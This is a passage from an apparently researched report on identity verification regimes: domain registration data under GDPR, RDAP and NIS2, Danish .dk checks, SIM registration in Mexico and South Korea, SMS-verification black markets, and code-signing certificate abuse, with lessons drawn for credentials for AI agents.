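The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts the use of personal data and can apply to companies outside Europe, took effect in May 2018. Nobody was sure how it applied to WHOIS, and the industry responded by removing personal data from the public directory worldwide. Registrars still collected the details, but investigators could no longer use the directory to find real names or spot patterns in false ones. ICANN also paused its accuracy sampling, so there was no later round to measure whether the hidden records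 became more or less accurate.

WHOIS was also poorly suited to restricted access because it was designed to give everyone the same data. The Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP) replaced it for generic top-level domains on 28 January 2025 (ICANN, 2025). RDAP can give different data to different people, so a server could show a verified police officer a name that it hides from everyone else. But the protocol does not determine who qualifies for this access. Mondaq's *From WHOIS to RDAP* notes that tiered access is not yet a standard feature.

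### Asking for a name

In November 2023 ICANN opened a central service for requesting hidden data, the Registration Data Request Service (RDRS). A requester fills in a form, explains the legal grounds and attaches documents. The service passes the request to the registrar, which decides whether to disclose anything. Registrars could choose whether to take part.

Over the two-year pilot, users looked up more than 40,400 domain names but submitted about 3,700 requests, according to ICANN (2026). Registrars approved 26% of the requests and denied 55%. The other 19% were partly approved or concerned data that was already public. Trademark and other intellectual property owners made 32% of the requests, and law enforcement made 16%. Participating registrars held 60% of generic domain names at the peak in February 2025 and 46% at the end of the pilot.

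That is a little under 1,000 full approvals worldwide in two years, while Britain's DVLA sells car park companies millions of vehicle keeper records a year. The two systems serve different needs, but the contrast shows how much access rules can matter once a registry exists.

The service was also expensive. In *RDRS may not be dead* and earlier posts on his trade news site, Murphy (2025) calculated that the first year cost ICANN about $300 per request in running costs alone, or $3,181 per approved request with half of the development costs included. Monthly requests had fallen to 68 by June 2025, when ten registrars left.

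CircleID's *Meeting Report ICANN's Registration Data Request Service Requestor Experiences* (2024) records requesters' complaints that registrars gave no clear reasons for refusing and that a bare "denied" was not enough. In the ICANN Business Constituency's *BC Comment on RDRS Policy Alignment Analysis* (2025), business users considered the service marginally helpful for routing requests but not a proven success.

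Tucows, a registrar that held around 10 million names, left the service in early 2025 and objected to how it counted refusals. Many of the requests Tucows received came from its own customers looking for help, and the system made it record these as denials, according to *Tiered Access Directory (TACO)*, a page from its OpenSRS brand. So the 55% figure overstates how often registrars turned down proper requests, though nobody seems to know by how much. Tucows kept its own request system, which charges regular commercial users at least $3,000 a year.

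One gap that probably mattered more than the denial rate was that the service could not verify that requesters who claimed to be police officers were. GNSO's *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025), by a committee of the ICANN body that makes policy for generic domain endings, recommended adding such checks, starting with law enforcement. A registry that hides names therefore needs a way to confirm who is searching it as well as who is listed in it.

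The other gap arises when a proxy service is the registrant. The service's details are already public, so a request could come back marked "publicly available" even though the requester had learned nothing about the customer. Registrars have no duty to disclose the customer's details, even when they own the proxy service, though some do so voluntarily. The committee asked for more policy work on this, but public comments on the idea were split.

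ICANN enforces some rules on disclosure requests. It received 77 complaints about these requests between September 2025 and March 2026, according to its *gTLD Registration Data Disclosure Requirements Post‑Registration Data Policy* (2026). It closed 47 as out of scope, for example because the complainant had no evidence of sending the registrar a request, and investigated registrars in 26 cases.

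### Acting on abuse without finding the owner

As owners' names became harder to obtain, ICANN's contracts began to put more weight on stopping abuse. Since April 2024, registries have had to act promptly against certain kinds of abuse and give the public a clear way to report it. This fits Clayton and Mansfield's observation a decade earlier that people who want a fraudulent site taken down usually go to the hosting company, or sometimes the registrar, and that the accuracy of the ownership record only occasionally matters to them.

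It is not clear how much the new duties have helped. ICANN audited the registries of 21 generic domain endings between October 2024 and October 2025, according to CADE's *ICANN releases January 2026 audit report on gTLD registry compliance*. The auditors reviewed documents and the registries' websites. Such a review can show whether a registry has a reporting channel and follows its procedures, but not whether phishing has decreased.

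The equivalent for agents would be to require hosting companies and model providers to cut off an agent that causes harm. Cutting off MJ Rathbun would have been quicker than finding its operator, but it would not have given Shambaugh anyone to hold responsible.

### Verification by law

The EU has turned the contractual duty into a legal one. *Article 28, Database of domain name registration data*, part of the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, requires registries and registrars to keep accurate and complete data and to have procedures for verifying it. They must publish data that is not personal, such as a company's name. They must also give legitimate requesters access to specific personal data, and Moynihan notes that they must respond to requests within 72 hours. Companies outside the EU must comply if they offer their services there.

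The NIS2 directive takes effect through national laws, which countries have been slow to pass. Only Belgium, Croatia, Italy and Lithuania had put Article 28 into law by the October 2024 deadline. The laws and drafts also differ. Croatia's law lets authorities refuse or delete a domain name if the registrant does not comply, while a Czech draft included fines of about $2 million. Article 28 doesn't specify who must verify the data, which details they must verify, or how, as the Dutch registry SIDN complained in *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off*. One country could therefore accept an email reply as verification while another demands identity documents. Moynihan warned that companies might choose the country with the loosest rules.

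Germany's law took effect on 6 December 2025. Registries and registrars there still divide the work by contract, and the industry association eco has published a template for them, according to CircleID's *NIS2*. In March 2026 the registrar IONOS made the registration data of all its business customers public again and withdrew its WHOIS privacy option, according to webhosting.today's *NIS2 is reshaping hosting whether you are ready or not* (2026). The hosting company Hetzner hired a firm to verify new customers. Germany's .de registry now runs an automatic risk assessment whenever someone registers a name or changes the owner's details, according to IP Twins' *NIS2 for domain name managers* (2026).

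These changes show that companies will check customers when the law requires it, but it is too early to tell whether checking reduces fraud. Germany's rules are a year old, and Austria's have applied only since 1 October 2026, according to nic.at's *NIS2 and NISG2026*.

The best evidence on fraud comes from Denmark, whose registry began strict identity checks well before NIS2. A count in November 2017 found 3,075 suspected scam shops with .dk addresses, or 6.73% of all active .dk web shops, according to *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* by DIFO, the organisation that was responsible for .dk. DIFO then tightened the checks on Danish and foreign customers. By March 2018 the number had fallen to 475, and after further checks on foreign customers about 50 remained, or 0.12%, according to DIFO's *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down*.

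The registry sorted foreign applicants by risk (DIFO, 2018). Low-risk applicants could use the domain name at once but had to prove their identity within 30 days. High-risk applicants had to do so before the name would work. The registry removed 3,816 names whose holders did not produce documents.

DIFO commissioned the counts itself, and they cover suspected scams, not proven ones. Court-ordered seizures probably account for some of the fall. Even so, a drop from about 3,000 to 50 within roughly a year is hard to explain without the identity checks. The scammers may have moved to other domain endings, in which case the checks would still have protected shoppers who trusted .dk but done little for anyone else.

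Denmark has kept and extended the system. New registrants with a Danish country code must now verify their identity with MitID, the national electronic ID, within 30 days or the registry suspends their domain names, according to Punktum dk's *Data and ID verification of registrants*. Since June 2026, anyone who looks up a .dk name can also see whether its holder has passed the check, as Punktum dk's *We are now displaying the registrant's ID status* (2026) announced.

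The registry still contacted 953 registrants about misused names in 2025, according to Punktum dk's *dk a secure domain*. Registrants who had not already passed a check then had to produce a passport, driving licence or similar document. The registry reports that the abuse usually stopped soon after it contacted the registrant and the hosting company or registrar.

Competition for customers had kept registrars from checking registrants' details. Denmark avoided this problem for .dk names because every registrar that sells them must accept the same registry's rules, so none could win customers by asking fewer questions, although a customer could still buy a .com name instead. Competing issuers of agent credentials would face the same pressure unless websites rejected credentials from careless issuers. Agent naming systems based on domain names would inherit the uneven checks behind those names.

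## Real-name registration of phones and online accounts

Many websites text a code to a new user's phone number and open the account once the user enters it. This shows that somebody can receive messages at that number, but the number can be traced to a person only if the phone company knows who its customer is. Many governments therefore require people to register phone numbers under their real names. South Korea went further between 2007 and 2012 by requiring large websites to check the identity of anyone who wanted to post a comment. An AI agent that opens accounts faces the same checks, so their strength affects how easily its owner can stay anonymous.

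### Where the check happens

Laws that require people to register SIM cards in their names mainly target prepaid customers. Phone companies already ask customers on monthly contracts for their names because they want to know who will pay the bill, but prepaid customers pay first, so the companies have no such reason to ask. Prepaid cards made up 77% of mobile connections worldwide in 2013, according to *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013), a paper by the mobile operators' trade body, GSMA.

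Mexico has tried both a weak and a strong version of the check. Under a register it set up in 2009, customers could text in their details or visit a shop, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Some Mexico's Cell Phone Owners Get a Service Reprieve*. The details included the CURP, a code that identifies each person in the national population registry. Nobody could tell from a text message whether the sender was the person named in it. A shop clerk can at least compare a face with a photograph, but the phone companies sold through thousands of distributors and agents, who could not always verify what customers told them.

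Since January 2026, phone companies in Mexico have had to check the details on a customer's voter card, passport or national identity document against government records, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Mobile line registration in Mexico*. Customers who register remotely must also provide "proof of life", evidence that a live person is making the request. The company records the customer's name, CURP and phone number, the source it consulted and the result. If a crime involves the number, investigators can ask the company whose it is.

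A database lookup can detect invented identities, but it can't establish who will use the phone later. The Mexican rules partly allow for this by distinguishing a line's holder from its end user, whom the company can also link to the line. An individual may hold up to ten lines with a provider, while companies and people with business activities have no limit. A company could hold thousands of lines, so investigators might have to ask it who was using each one.

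### South Korea's rule for large websites

South Korea instead put the check at the website. Public opposition defeated a plan for online identity checks in 2003, and an election law then introduced them for election-related sites, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012). A broader rule, which required users of the sites it covered to pass an identity check before commenting, followed a series of celebrity suicides that many people blamed on malicious comments. It started in June 2007 with 37 major sites and some government ones, according to APC, a network of digital rights groups whose South Korean member campaigned against the rule. The government first applied it to sites with more than 300,000 daily visits and in 2009 lowered the threshold to 100,000, which brought in most major websites.

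The rule seems to have done little to reduce abuse. Korea IT Times, quoted by Global Voices, called the effort largely ineffective, citing a study of malicious comments by the regulator, the Korea Communications Commission. JURIST's *South Korea high court overturns real name requirement for posting online* (2012) reports that the Constitutional Court also concluded that the rule had done little to curb anonymous libel.

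Such findings don't measure how much abuse there would have been without the rule, but the most likely error would make the rule look more effective than it was. Facebook and Twitter were exempt, as Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012) notes, while local services such as Cyworld, Naver and Daum had to comply. If the most abusive users moved to foreign sites, comments on Korean sites would have improved even if people wrote just as much abuse overall.

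The rule also created a security risk that its supporters probably did not expect. In 2011 attackers stole the personal information of more than 35 million people, over half the population, from the social network Cyworld. Korea IT Times blamed the real-name policy for making Korean websites prime targets. The policy is only part of the explanation, since a popular social network would have held a lot of personal information anyway. But it did make many separate companies handle identity data, and poor security at one of them was enough to expose most of the country's personal information.

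A leak of this kind also undermines the identity checks, because criminals can use the stolen details to pass as someone else. *South Korea's real-name net law is rejected by court* (BBC News, 2012) reports complaints that the system had made identity theft easier.

The Constitutional Court struck the rule down unanimously on 23 August 2012. The judges said it discouraged dissent because people feared punishment (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). They treated it as a form of prior restraint, a restriction on speech before anyone has said anything unlawful, and found that it violated users' privacy. They also noted that users had moved to overseas sites where they could stay anonymous, which put Korean companies at a disadvantage.

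Hiding users' names from the public would not fully meet the court's objection about dissent, because a person who fears punishment cares mainly about whether the authorities can identify them. The civic group PSPD made a similar point in *Welcoming the Constitutional Court’s Decision against Real Name Registration*, arguing that people censor themselves once a site has verified their name, even when what they have to say is lawful.

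But the court later upheld identity checks on public institutions' message boards by five votes to four, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

### Mexico's three attempts

Mexico's government wanted its 2009 register of mobile phone users to reduce telephone extortion and kidnapping. On the eve of the 2010 deadline, about 26 million people, or 30% of the country's mobile phone users, had not registered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Personal cellphone data end up for sale at Mexico flea market* (2010). Some thought the government would spy on dissidents, and others expected the data to leak. That April, traders at a Mexico City flea market were selling confidential data from official registries, covering millions of people, for a few thousand dollars. The sales may have discouraged people from registering, even if none of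 the data came from the phone register.

Mexico repealed the register in 2011, according to the law firm CMS's *Controversy in Mexico around the creation of the National Registry*. GSMA lists the senate's reasons, including a 40% rise in daily extortion calls and an 8% rise in kidnappings between 2009 and 2010. These figures are weak evidence that the register failed, because the registration deadline was not until April 2010 and crime might have risen faster without the register.

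The senate's other reasons were better. Criminals could use SIM cards that weren't in their own names, and a false entry could lead to a victim of identity theft being wrongly accused. People had no incentive to update their details. The register also gave criminals new reasons to steal phones, register them fraudulently or bring in SIM cards from abroad.

In 2021, congress approved a second register, which would have required biometric data such as fingerprints. The Supreme Court invalidated it in April 2022, before it could produce any results. According to the court's press release, SCJN (2022), other measures would have protected public safety equally well with less harm to privacy. Mexico City's human rights commission, CDHCM (2022), welcomed the ruling and repeated its view that nobody had shown a causal link between registration and less crime.

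The third register, which started on 9 January 2026, collects less data. The phone companies keep no biometric data, and the regulator, the Telecommunications Regulatory Commission (CRT), says the government has no central database of users. Anyone with an older prepaid line had until 30 June to register it or lose all services except emergency calls and a few others.

By late June, the companies had linked only 63 million lines. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico extends cell phone registration deadline as millions remain unregistered* reports that the CRT replaced the deadline with ten new ones, set by the last digit of the phone number and running from 15 August to 31 December. Over a third of the linked lines, 22.8 million, belonged to contract customers whose names the companies already had, so linking them involved little or no loss of anonymity.

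Some contract customers learned that their line had been linked only when they received a message saying so. According to *Hola, tu línea ya está vinculada a tu CURP* (Gutiérrez, 2026), the CRT had allowed this. It saved millions of people a trip to a shop, but it also meant that some never looked at the record in their name. The rules do let customers look up which lines a company has linked to them.

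The prospect of losing service seems to have persuaded many people to register their lines. The number of registered lines passed 100 million by early November (Medina, 2026, *José Merino celebra que México alcance 100 millones de líneas celulares vinculadas*) and reached 107.8 million on 5 December (Periódico Correo, 2026, *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares*). That is more than the 103.2 million people who use mobile phones in Mexico, but many people have several lines, so not everyone has necessarily registered. Estimates of the total number of lines range from 120 million to 154 million, so the registered share could be between 70% and 90%.

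### Chips with somebody else's name

As the June deadline approached, dozens of social media adverts offered "already registered" SIM cards for 50 to 400 pesos, according to *Imparable, mercado negro de chips; ven fracaso en el registro de celulares* (Villa y Caña, 2026). The sellers promised that buyers would not have to provide a CURP, a voter card or a face scan.

The CRT replied that these were either frauds or older lines that would stop working if nobody registered them, according to Cuarto Poder's *Mercado negro de chips registrados es investigado*. The CRT also argued that criminals' eagerness to sell such chips confirmed how much they had depended on anonymity.

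Some of the adverts were probably frauds, but not every chip fits the CRT's description. A journalist discovered that someone had linked his CURP to a black-market chip, according to El Imparcial's *Periodista descubre que su CURP está vinculada ilegalmente a un chip* (2026). In August, a customer who went to a phone company's shop to transfer two lines said staff offered him two chips already in somebody's name, according to El Punto Crítico's *Persiste venta informal de SIMs sin registro oficial* (2026). He turned them down, but the staff also gave him two unregistered SIM cards as part of a promotion. Nearby stalls were selling unregistered chips for 50 pesos with 50 pesos of airtime included, so the chip itself was practically free.

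These accounts show why a genuine identity may lead to the wrong person. The journalist's CURP was real, but an investigator who traced the chip would have found a man who knew nothing about it. These are individual cases, so they don't establish how many false entries the register contains.

The risk is greatest when the person who checks customers' identities is dishonest. A clerk sees customers' documents every day and could reuse their details to register other lines. Checking those details against a state database would not necessarily expose the fraud, because the details are correct. GSMA notes that some criminals in Australia reportedly bought phone shops to get a steady supply of untraceable SIM cards.

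Straw holders are a different problem because they may take part knowingly. A person might register a line for a fee, as a favour, or under threat. Proof of life does not help here, because the right person is in front of the camera, and it cannot prevent the line from changing hands a week later.

Limits on the number of lines per person make this harder. Someone who wants 1,000 Mexican numbers from one provider would have to find at least 100 people to register ten lines each, and each of them might talk to the police. The limit doesn't apply to companies, so one straw company could register all 1,000. A limit on agent IDs that exempted companies would have the same weakness, and one straw company might then hold IDs for a very large number of agents.

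### The price of a verified account

Most people who want fake accounts can pay a vendor instead of buying a SIM card themselves. The vendor receives the verification codes that websites send to its phone numbers and passes them on. Many of these vendors run SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards, and also route internet traffic through mobile networks to disguise where it comes from.

Researchers at Cambridge track what this service costs through the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes the index, which collects daily prices for text message verification on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The researchers identified 17 vendors and narrowed them to the ten with the most traffic. They use four at a time to calculate the index and keep the others in reserve.

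The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

| Type of verification | Average price |
|---|---|
| Number from Japan | $4.93 |
| Number from Australia | $3.24 |
| Number from the United States | $0.26 |
| Number from the United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Number from Russia | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp account | $1.02 |
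| Telegram account | $0.89 |
| Amazon account | $0.12 |
| X or Instagram account | $0.10 |
| Shopify account | $0.08 |

At these prices, 1,000 verifications would cost about $100 with British numbers and nearly $5,000 with Japanese ones. Verifications are cheap partly because one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Anton Dek, who co-led the research, says vendors recover the cost of the card on popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram and then profit from the other platforms.

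These are asking prices, and a purchase does not always work. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. At the first vendor's rate, a buyer would need nearly five attempts per account on average.

Much of the difference came from the type of number. Businesses can buy virtual numbers by the thousand, but these often carry data that reveals their origin, and many platforms block them. A physical SIM card from an ordinary phone company is much harder to tell apart from a normal customer's, but the vendor then needs large banks of phones or similar equipment. A platform can therefore make fake accounts more expensive by being stricter about the numbers it accepts, without learning anyone's name.

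Accounts on WhatsApp and Telegram also cost more because other users can see the phone number and tell which country it comes from. The Cambridge team found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, which they think reflects demand from influence campaigns. They found no such link between elections and prices for platforms such as Facebook, where someone can register an account with a Russian number and use it to post about American politics.

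This limits what one country can achieve by making its own numbers expensive. Expensive Japanese numbers protect people who distrust messages from foreign numbers, but they do little about Facebook accounts, because the buyer can choose a number from whichever country is cheapest. The same applies to AI agents on websites that don't show where an account came from.

Some demand already comes from automated accounts. The university cites an earlier study that found 1,140 accounts on X using generative AI to run automated conversations. Verifying that many accounts at the average price for X would have cost about $114.

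### Do the benefits hold up?

Supporters argue that registration makes abuse harder and gives investigators a starting point, and both claims are plausible. In a 2003 debate, a Swiss politician said that prepaid phones were involved in 60% to 70% of interception operations, and in 90% to 100% of those in organised crime cases. According to the CRT, 166 countries require identification for SIM cards.

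The Cambridge prices offer some support for the first claim. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo identification rules. But the two effects are hard to separate, and identification rules alone can't explain the high prices if 166 countries have them and only a few are this expensive. A badly enforced rule may add almost nothing to the price.

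Russia provides a more direct test, although of a different kind of law. It banned registering accounts on behalf of third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, but those operating from Russia went on selling numbers from other countries. The law evidently affected the supply of Russian numbers, while customers who did not need one could carry on as before. Britain passed a ban on SIM farms in April 2025, and the Cambridge researchers suggest using their index to measure its effect.

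The second claim, that registration helps investigators, had little evidence behind it in 2013. GSMA found no empirical evidence that compulsory registration reduced crime, though it had a reason to be sceptical because its members would bear much of the cost. But after the London bombings of July 2005, a British group that included police and intelligence agencies had also concluded that registration "would not deliver any significant new benefits to the investigatory process". The group's conclusion is more persuasive, because investigators would normally be the most likely to want such a register. The European Commission asked EU countries for evidence in 2012 and also found no need for a common approach.

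Registration can still solve some cases. Some offenders carelessly use a phone in their own name, and a straw holder may be able to tell the police who paid them, though someone whose identity was stolen usually can't say who stole it. An investigator can't tell from the record alone which kind of person it names, so police who treat it as proof rather than a lead may arrest the wrong person.

Registration also harms people who have done nothing wrong. By 2013, Rwanda had disconnected more than 485,000 SIM cards because their holders missed the registration deadline, even after several extensions. Some people live far from a registration office or have no identity documents, and many poorer customers depend on prepaid phones. GSMA argued for voluntary registration instead, with access to mobile payments or government services as the incentive. That would lead honest customers to register,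 but a person planning extortion would forgo the services and stay unregistered.

Mexico's new register should provide better evidence than its first one did, because the state database makes invented identities harder to use and phone companies are cutting off unregistered lines. The last deadline is 31 December 2026, so 2027 will be the first full year to check for a fall in extortion calls. Foreign SIM cards could still weaken the effect, and the CRT has put off deciding how to link roaming lines until after the 2026 World Cup.

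## Signed software and identity certificates

A signed program carries its maker's name, and any computer that receives the program can check the signature without asking anyone's permission. By contrast, an investigator who wants to know who holds a phone number has to ask the phone company. Credentials for AI agents would work much like signed programs. Software signatures have a long history of abuse, and researchers have found correctly signed malware from as early as 2003.

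### From developer to user

Suppose a small firm wants to distribute a Windows program. It creates a pair of keys and sends the public one to a certificate authority, a company that checks identities and issues certificates, usually for a fee. The authority looks the firm up in company registers and other databases. If it is satisfied, it signs a certificate that links the firm's name to its public key.

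When the program is ready, the firm computes the program's hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. The firm signs the hash with its private key and distributes the program, signature and certificate together. Many firms also get a timestamp from another trusted company, which signs the hash along with the current time. Certificates expire after a few years at most, but people may keep a program much longer. If the firm signed and timestamped the program before the certificate expired, the signature stays valid afterwards.

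The user's computer recomputes the hash, checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the certificate leads back to an authority it already trusts. If all the checks pass, Windows shows the firm's name as a verified publisher. Otherwise it warns that the publisher is unknown, although the user can often run the program anyway.

A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the file since someone signed it with a particular private key, and that an authority had issued a certificate connecting that key to a firm's name. It doesn't show whether the program is safe, whether anyone else had the key, whether the authority checked the firm properly, or who controls the firm.

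### Stolen keys

The first systematic study of signed malware suggested that criminals mainly used certificates stolen from honest developers. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, in *Certified Malware* (2017), started with antivirus records of more than a million signed files. They removed adware and other nuisance programs, whose makers often sign under their own names, and kept only files that at least 20 antivirus products considered malicious. That left 189 pieces of malware, correctly signed with a total of 111 certificates.

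To infer how criminals had obtained each certificate, the researchers looked at the other programs signed with it. If some were harmless, someone had probably stolen the key from an honest developer. If all were malware, the researchers searched business directories for the company named in the certificate. A real company at the same address suggested that criminals had impersonated it, while no match suggested a shell company.

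| How criminals probably got the certificate | Certificates | Share revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Stole a developer's key | 72 | 15.3% |
| Impersonated a real person or company | 22 | 40.9% |
| Used a shell company | 5 | 80.0% |

Three more certificates belonged to developers whose infected computers had signed malware without their knowledge. Some of the apparent impersonations may have been thefts, because the researchers couldn't find every harmless program that a certificate had signed. They emailed 23 publishers whose keys seemed to be stolen. All eight who replied confirmed that the certificates were theirs, and five had not known about the abuse. Tracing these certificates led to another victim, as it does with the hacked websites in phishing reports.

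Some antivirus products also failed to check signatures properly. Kim and colleagues copied signatures from other programs and attached them to ransomware. The signatures were invalid because they didn't match the files, yet 34 antivirus products missed at least one sample they had previously detected. A website would have the same weakness if it accepted agent credentials without verifying them.

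### A market in new certificates

A year later, Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, found signs that criminals were moving from stolen keys to certificates issued specially for them. The researchers searched 28 forums and dozens of other sites and identified four main vendors. An ordinary certificate cost $350 to $500, and an extended-validation (EV) certificate, which requires stricter checks by the authority, cost $1,600 to $3,000. The vendors said they got each certificate directly from an authority and sold it to only one customer. Some offered to replace a certificate cheaply or for free if security companies blacklisted it too soon.

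One vendor ran an online shop that displayed how many certificates were in stock. The researchers checked that number every five minutes for 104 days in 2017 and counted 41 sales worth $16,150.

To find out whether malware makers were using such certificates widely, Kozák and colleagues extracted 1,163 certificates from correctly signed malware. They could date the first abuse of 603 from timestamps, and about 45% of these had signed malware within a month of being issued. Thieves could be expected to steal keys at any point in a certificate's life, so this concentration suggests that criminals had obtained many of the certificates in order to sign malware.

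Five of the certificates probably came from the shop. Thawte, a certificate authority, had issued all five to British companies, each on a day when the shop added Thawte certificates to its stock. The researchers put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0005%. Their calculation assumes that Thawte was equally likely to issue a certificate on any day, including weekends, but the match would still be very unlikely without that assumption.

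The companies were young, some only about a month old. The researchers could not tell whether the vendor had set up shell companies or impersonated real ones. Only an impersonated company would have anyone to complain, and it would first have to discover the certificate.

### Signing as a service

Kozák and colleagues found no vendors who offered to sign malware for their customers, although a security company had reported such services earlier. By May 2025, a group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest was running such a service. According to Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026), customers uploaded malware and the group signed it through Artifact Signing, Microsoft's signing service for developers. The certificates lasted only 72 hours, but the group obtained more than a thousand of them through hundreds of accounts.

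Artifact Signing requires proof of identity, so Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) also mentions fabricated ones. Customers paid roughly $5,000 to $9,500, depending on how quickly they wanted access. That is several times the 2017 price of an EV certificate, perhaps because certificate authorities' checks had become harder to pass, though a signing service isn't quite the same product.

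One of Fox Tempest's customers, a ransomware group, bought adverts that led people searching for Microsoft Teams to a fake installer that Fox Tempest had signed. In some cases, the group then deployed ransomware on the victims' networks.

In May 2026 Microsoft announced a lawsuit against Fox Tempest, seized its website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. Microsoft had already revoked certificates and closed accounts, but the group kept adapting and tried to move its customers to another company's signing service. Stricter checks at one certificate authority protect users less if their computers also trust an authority with laxer checks.

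Microsoft previously had a good record. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 3.2 million signed malicious files that security companies and researchers had collected up to late 2024. They found so little abuse of Microsoft's certificates that they thought the company might be highly effective at preventing it. Fox Tempest was active within months of the end of their data. An issuer's clean record may partly mean that criminals have not yet tried very hard to abuse its certificates.

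Criminals can also attack the certificate authority itself. In April 2026, they sent support staff at DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, malware disguised as a customer's screenshot, according to SecurityWeek. They used an infected computer to reach an internal portal and obtain EV signing certificates, more than twenty according to heise online's *After malware attack*. DigiCert found one infected computer the next day but did not find another until 14 April.

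SANS reports that DigiCert revoked the certificates within 24 hours of discovering them. According to Expel's *Introducing CylindricalCanine*, outside researchers had noticed the malicious certificates and alerted DigiCert, which then identified the intrusion. Some of the certificates named existing DigiCert customers that had already passed its checks, so better identity checks would not have helped.

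False identities can still give investigators useful clues, as fake details in domain records did. The makers of the BaoLoader malware used dozens of companies in the United States, Panama and Malaysia to request certificates, according to Expel. The Panamanian companies revealed the group's involvement because, according to Expel's *The history of AppSuite*, a database of about 1,500 organisations with abused certificates showed no other criminals using companies from Panama.

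### The "Stripe, Inc" test

Certificates also identify websites. Before issuing an extended validation (EV) certificate, a certificate authority checks which company operates the site, and browsers used to display that company's name prominently. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The payments company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware, and nothing prevented Carroll from using the same name in another state.

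Carroll spent $100 on the company and $77 on an EV certificate from the authority Comodo (Willison, *12th December 2017*, 2017). Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes him saying it took less than an hour of his time. Apple's Safari browser then showed "Stripe, Inc" in place of his site's address, so a fraudster would not even have needed a convincing web address.

The certificate was accurate, since the Kentucky company existed and Carroll controlled it. Comodo (now Sectigo) revoked it anyway, as it recounts in *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe*. Another authority then issued a certificate for the same company. Hardeman (2018) complained on a Mozilla mailing list that this second certificate fully complied with the EV rules.

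In 2019 Chrome and Firefox moved company names out of the address bar and into a panel that users have to open. Google's Chrome team said users did not seem to act more cautiously when the name was missing. Carroll's test had already shown that a displayed name could mislead users.

An agent credential that gave only a company's name would have the same weakness. Software could check the company's identity more reliably by comparing its registration number and place of registration, but only if it already knew which company to expect.

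### When the applicant pays the certifier

Certificate authorities earn their money from the firms they check, not from the people who rely on the certificates. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied the effects of a similar arrangement at TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices and let sites that passed display its seal.

Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with the results of SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and checked for spyware by installing the programs the site offered. Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

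Economists call this adverse selection. A dubious site has more to gain from a reassuring seal than a site that people already trust, so if the checks are easy, dubious sites will apply more often. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show when a seal is informative. Let P(T) be the share of all sites that are trustworthy, U mean that a site is untrustworthy, and S mean that it has a seal. The share of sealed sites that are trustworthy is then:

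P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / [P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | U) × P(U)]

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have one. Suppose that 95% of sites are trustworthy, and that 4% of trustworthy sites and 10% of untrustworthy ones have seals. Only about 88% of the sites with seals are then trustworthy, so a visitor who sees a seal should trust the site less.

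Edelman's post *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* pointed out that certifiers are paid for each certification but earn nothing for rejecting an applicant. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, acknowledged that its tests did not match TRUSTe's rules exactly. A site could send someone hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the seal. But visitors seem to treat a seal as a general sign of honesty, so it can mislead them even when a site follows TRUSTe's rules.

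Paid certification can work better than this. BBBOnline, a competing scheme with somewhat stricter requirements, seemed to provide a modest positive signal.

It is less clear whether competition has made certificate authorities careless about signed software. Zhao and colleagues found no significant relationship between the price of an authority's certificates and the number that criminals abused, but they compared only ten authorities and could easily have missed a real relationship. Sectigo, Comodo and WoSign did account for a much larger share of abused certificates than of legitimate ones.

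### Hardware, expiry dates and public logs

Industry rules announced in 2016 require developers to keep their private keys on secure hardware, such as a USB token, so that thieves cannot copy them. Developers can still sell the token. The vendors that Kozák and colleagues studied already delivered EV certificates by mailing the tokens to customers. Fox Tempest did the signing itself, so it did not need to hand over a key.

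Authorities also shortened the maximum life of signing certificates from 39 months to 459 days in February 2026, according to DigiCert's *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates*. This gives a thief less time to use a stolen key. It will make less difference to criminals who get their own certificates, because they already prefer short ones. Zhao and colleagues found that 84% of the abused certificates that criminals had obtained directly from authorities lasted about a year, compared with 29% of those on harmless software. The signature on timestamped malware also stays valid after the certificate expires.

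Certificate authorities therefore still need to revoke abused certificates, but they had revoked only 17.56% of the 11,797 certificates in the same data that were used to sign malware. In one case, Sectigo revoked an attacker's first two certificates and then issued the attacker 16 more.

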